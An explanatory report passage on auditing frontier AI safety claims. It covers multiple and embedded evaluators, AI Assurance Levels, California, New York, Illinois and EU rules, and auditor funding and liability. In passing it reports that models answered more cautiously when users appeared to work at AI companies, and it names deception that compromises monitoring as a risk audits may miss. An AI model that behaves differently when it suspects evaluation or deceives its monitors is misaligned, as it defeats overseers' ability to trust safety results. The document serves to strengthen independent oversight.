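Another reply is to use several auditors. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to bring in multiple evaluation organisations and let them report where their conclusions differ. A developer would find it harder to tailor its writing to three auditors with different methods than to one. The benefit is smaller if all three rely on similar language models, which can miss the same faults.

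The letter also asks evaluators to be open about their methods, which is harder when the checks are hidden. A reasonable compromise is to publish the kinds of check and the scoring rules in advance, then release the specific prompts once the auditor has stopped using them. Readers could then judge the audit after some delay, and the developer couldn't practise on prompts still in use.

Goldberg and colleagues conclude that models can't fully replace human experts in this work. Human reviewers are useful mainly because they can ask questions that nobody put on the list, such as why a card has no results for the setting where most customers use the model. But a fluent explanation can persuade them too, so they should see the raw evidence along with the auditor's summary.

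## Who would run these checks, and what does the law require?

Companies, outside evaluators, regulators, journals and members of the public could all act on a fault that software finds in a safety claim, but at present the company usually decides what happens. It can correct its system card, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did in 2026. A conference can refuse a paper with unresolved problems, but companies publish system cards on their own websites, so no editor can block them. Outside evaluators and the public can publish what they found and hope the company responds. Regulators have only recently had much to enforce. California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026, laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028.

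### How companies respond to outside findings

The best evidence on how companies respond voluntarily to evaluation findings is discouraging. Casper, Singh and colleagues collected 1,120 findings about frontier models from 449 evaluation reports for the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026). They classed 211 as adverse findings that might point to a credible safety hazard, and 179 met their criteria for a significant risk. They found no specific and proportionate company response on the public record for 154 of those 179 (86%). Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some form, but only one case led to binding action.

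A response counted only if the company publicly described a specific fix, such as a new safeguard, and explicitly linked it to the finding. A company that quietly fixed a problem would count as not having responded, so the share of findings that companies ignored is probably lower than 86%. Outsiders often can't tell a quiet fix from no fix, but rerunning the original test on the next version of the model would often show whether the problem was fixed. This would be one of the most useful jobs to automate where the evaluator still has the test and access to the model.

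### What companies have offered evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the AI industry to slow down and proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to confirm that they had done so. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) reports that evaluators at Anthropic would get access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI is also expanding its work with outside evaluators.

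Critics interviewed by Krywko doubt that embedded evaluators would stay independent. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, expects the evaluators to befriend staff and find it harder to criticise the company. Legal scholar Lilian Edwards thinks decisions about redaction will be political and commercial. Admitting several evaluation organisations, as the AI Evaluator Forum asks in its open letter, would help somewhat, though all of them would still depend on the company for access.

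Chiodo also says that giving an auditor a million documents is no better than giving them nothing, because auditors mainly need access to people. A language model can search that many documents, which weakens the claim that they are useless. But auditors would still need to talk to people, because the files may not record why a team dropped a test or who objected to a release.

Embedded evaluators may also see unusual behaviour from the models. In August the nonprofit laboratory Transluce reported that frontier models gave somewhat more cautious answers when the user appeared to be an employee of an AI company. The average effect was small, but an automated test run from inside a company should avoid revealing its origin.

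### A plan for professional audits

Brundage and colleagues propose frontier AI auditing, which is closer to financial auditing. An independent outsider with "deep, secure access to non-public information" checks whether a company's safety and security claims are true and compares its systems and practices with relevant standards. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions.

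| Level | Length of audit | Main access | What the audit can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an interface, with safety classifiers on or off; some internal documents | Gaps between what the documents describe and what staff do |
| AAL-2 | Months or more | Some model internals; samples of training and test logs; safety documents; staff interviews | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
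| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, their weights and training data; any process or decision | Deception that also compromises the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware inspections and unannounced visits | Entirely new ways of cheating |

For the invented test HR-1000, an auditor at AAL-1 could try its own harmful prompts on the model but would mostly trust the company's account of the 98% figure. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat a sample of the company's own tests, which might include HR-1000, and confirm that the tested model was the one in public use. AAL-2 is therefore the first level that reliably includes rerunning some of the company's tests. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable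 by mid-year. AAL-3 and AAL-4 need methods that don't fully exist yet, including some of the secure hardware and cryptography that could verify claims about unreleased models.

They very roughly estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels. An automated audit of 50 test tasks costs about $6, so most of the money presumably pays for people and secure access.

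The plan automates only part of the auditing. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, and look at new releases and incidents as they happen. Software would continuously monitor whatever changes fastest, such as the model's behaviour through its public interface. An important change would automatically suspend the audit certificate until someone had reviewed the change. An AI system might also summarise files too sensitive for the auditor to read, but the auditor would need a way to check the summaries, especially if the company's own model wrote them. People would still do much of the open-ended work of trying to break the model, because structured tests can miss new kinds of failure.

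Brundage and colleagues also point out in their plan that an auditor can assess one model correctly and still be wrong about the company. The public model might be well controlled while an internal research model, with wider permissions and fewer safeguards, goes unexamined. They therefore want auditors to look at the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Checking artifacts can't solve this problem by itself, because even a program that checked every number in a system card would not examine the rest of the company.

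### What four sets of rules require

The three American state laws follow much the same template, while the European Union has a voluntary code attached to a binding law.

| Rules | In force | What developers publish | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | A safety framework, and a transparency report with each new model | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Much the same | None |
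| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Much the same, with machine-readable summaries of risk assessments | Every year |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary; the AI Act duties behind it have applied since 2 August 2025 | Summaries of safety documents where these help to reduce risk | Outside evaluations, with exceptions |

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and to follow that framework. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can publish these summaries in a system card. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk,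 unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances.

New York's requirements are similar to California's, according to *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026). New York will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that neither state requires an independent audit.

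The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes furthest. Developers must provide summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". Large developers must also hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the act's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and misleading statements, and can see all materials reasonably necessary to do so. The auditor's report must describe the audit methods, any important failures to comply, the company's internal controls and any conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

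An auditor would have good grounds to compare published claims with the developer's records, because the audit covers the ban on misleading statements. But the act doesn't require the auditor to rerun any test. It also lets the developer restrict what auditors copy or take away and require them to work on its premises. An auditor might therefore have to run automated tools on the developer's machines, under the kind of supervised access described earlier.

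In Europe, a company can sign the code of practice to show that it complies with the AI Act. The code commits signatories to independent outside evaluations of their riskiest models, including after a model goes on the market, at least when they can find qualified evaluators. Brundage and colleagues noted in January 2026 that many developers had signed but that Meta and Chinese companies had not. Signatories send fuller safety reports to the EU's AI Office and keep model documentation for ten years. The European Commission has had power to enforce the Act's underlying duties since August 2026.

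### Which duties software could check

Software could check parts of nearly every duty in the state laws, but the wording usually leaves the most important question to a person.

| Duty | What a program can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | The document is online and covers the required topics | Whether the plan would control the risks |
| Publish a report with each new model | The required items are there by the release date | Whether a modified version is different enough to need a report |
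| Summarise risk assessments | The numbers match the logs, if the checker has them | Whether the summary is fair |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | A figure conflicts with the company's records | Whether the error matters, and whether the company acted reasonably |
| Report serious incidents on time | The time between two dates | Whether the incident qualifies, and when the company knew enough |
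| Undergo an annual audit (Illinois) | The report has every required part and a signature | Whether the company "substantially complied" |

None of the four sets of rules requires a developer to publish code, logs or a test harness. The public gets documents and summaries, so an outsider couldn't trace a number to its source or rerun the test. Auditors in Illinois may see such material privately, and the AI Act lets the European Commission ask for access to a model, including source code, when it carries out its own evaluation.

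California and Illinois also have no general requirement that developers keep the raw results of safety tests. Both states require developers to keep anything they redact from a published document for five years, and Illinois also requires them to keep the full audit report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years. The developer of HR-1000 could publish its 98% and delete the 1,000 transcripts the next day without breaking either record-keeping rule. Requiring developers to keep the logs and harness behind each published figure would cost little and make later audits much more useful.

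Many safety claims also fall outside the state laws. California and Illinois define a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. HR-1000 would matter under that definition if its prompts asked for help with biological weapons, but probably not if they were about drugs or harassment. Brundage and colleagues find that the California and New York laws don't cover harms such as emotional dependence on AI or encouragement of self-harm. The California and Illinois laws also apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a figure outsiders usually can't verify. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider whether people other than the developer can tell which models are covered.

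### The legal risk of a precise claim

Older laws against fraud and misleading advertising apply to a wider range of statements. Pao and colleagues, partners at the law firm Cooley, describe a lawsuit by investors in General Motors over its driverless car company, Cruise. Executives had said the cars were "fully driverless" and had "Level 4 autonomy". The court let the investors pursue the Level 4 claim because it could check the statement against the term's technical definition. It found "fully driverless" too loose, since investors would have understood only that nobody sat in the car as a safety driver. The court also compared Cruise's public account of an accident with what Cruise had to tell regulators. Cruise had publicly suggested that the car stopped on impact and had not disclosed that it dragged a pedestrian roughly 20 feet.

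Automated checks could find similar mismatches between a system card, a regulatory filing and a speech to investors. But the case also gives companies a reason to be vague. Pao and colleagues advise them that plain, nontechnical language is safer in public statements because it is harder to compare with a definition. That is sensible advice for a client, but it makes claims harder for software to check. Mandatory reports with fixed fields would reduce the problem because companies could not use looser wording to avoid a precise statement.

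An automated finding may also change a company's legal position. If a grader bug inflated the score on HR-1000, the developer could say it published the 98% figure in good faith. It would be harder to defend leaving the figure uncorrected after an auditor had sent the developer a working demonstration of the bug. The Illinois law allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case, so a member of the public who found the bug could report it but not sue under the act.

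California's SB 53 leaves companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify what they say, according to *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). This approach depends heavily on how the state uses what companies send it. The report recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. The first recommendation seems the most urgent for checking published claims, because the state can verify little from summaries and incident reports alone. Adopting the Illinois rules on audits and machine-readable summaries would be an obvious start.

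### Who pays the auditor, and who is liable?

Charities and AI companies pay for most outside evaluation. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to please the client, even if the current fee doesn't depend on the result. Insurers could pay instead, since they lose money when they misjudge a risk. Other options are a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry. There is little evidence on which would work best, and the plan recommends research before choosing one.

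Illinois lets the developer choose and pay its auditor. It forbids either side from having a financial interest in the other and from tying the fee to the findings. These rules are useful, but they would not meet AAL-3, which requires funding from someone other than the audited company.

The small number of frontier developers makes it even harder for auditors to be independent. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their income. A firm that audited only frontier AI companies, all paying the same fee, would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15%. People also move between organizations in the field. Since contributing to the Carnegie report, one person has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives companies' incident reports. Brundage and colleagues suggest waiting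 periods for people who move between companies and auditors. They also suggest a nonprofit body, whose standards would need government approval, to inspect the auditors and withdraw their accreditation if necessary.

An auditor might miss a fault that later injures people, or report one that doesn't exist and cause a company's share price to fall. Auditors have far less money than the companies they examine, so the threat of a lawsuit could deter them from auditing the riskiest models. Brundage and colleagues favour limited legal protection for auditors who work in good faith and follow accepted practice, but warn against making it so broad that neither the developer nor the auditor is responsible when something goes wrong.

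The Illinois act penalizes developers but sets no penalty for an auditor who reaches the wrong conclusion, so a dispute would presumably go through ordinary contract or negligence law. The lead auditor must sign the report and certify its results, so they probably couldn't blame the software for a mistake. An auditor who uses a language model to read a company's code should therefore measure how many faults the model misses before relying on a clean result.
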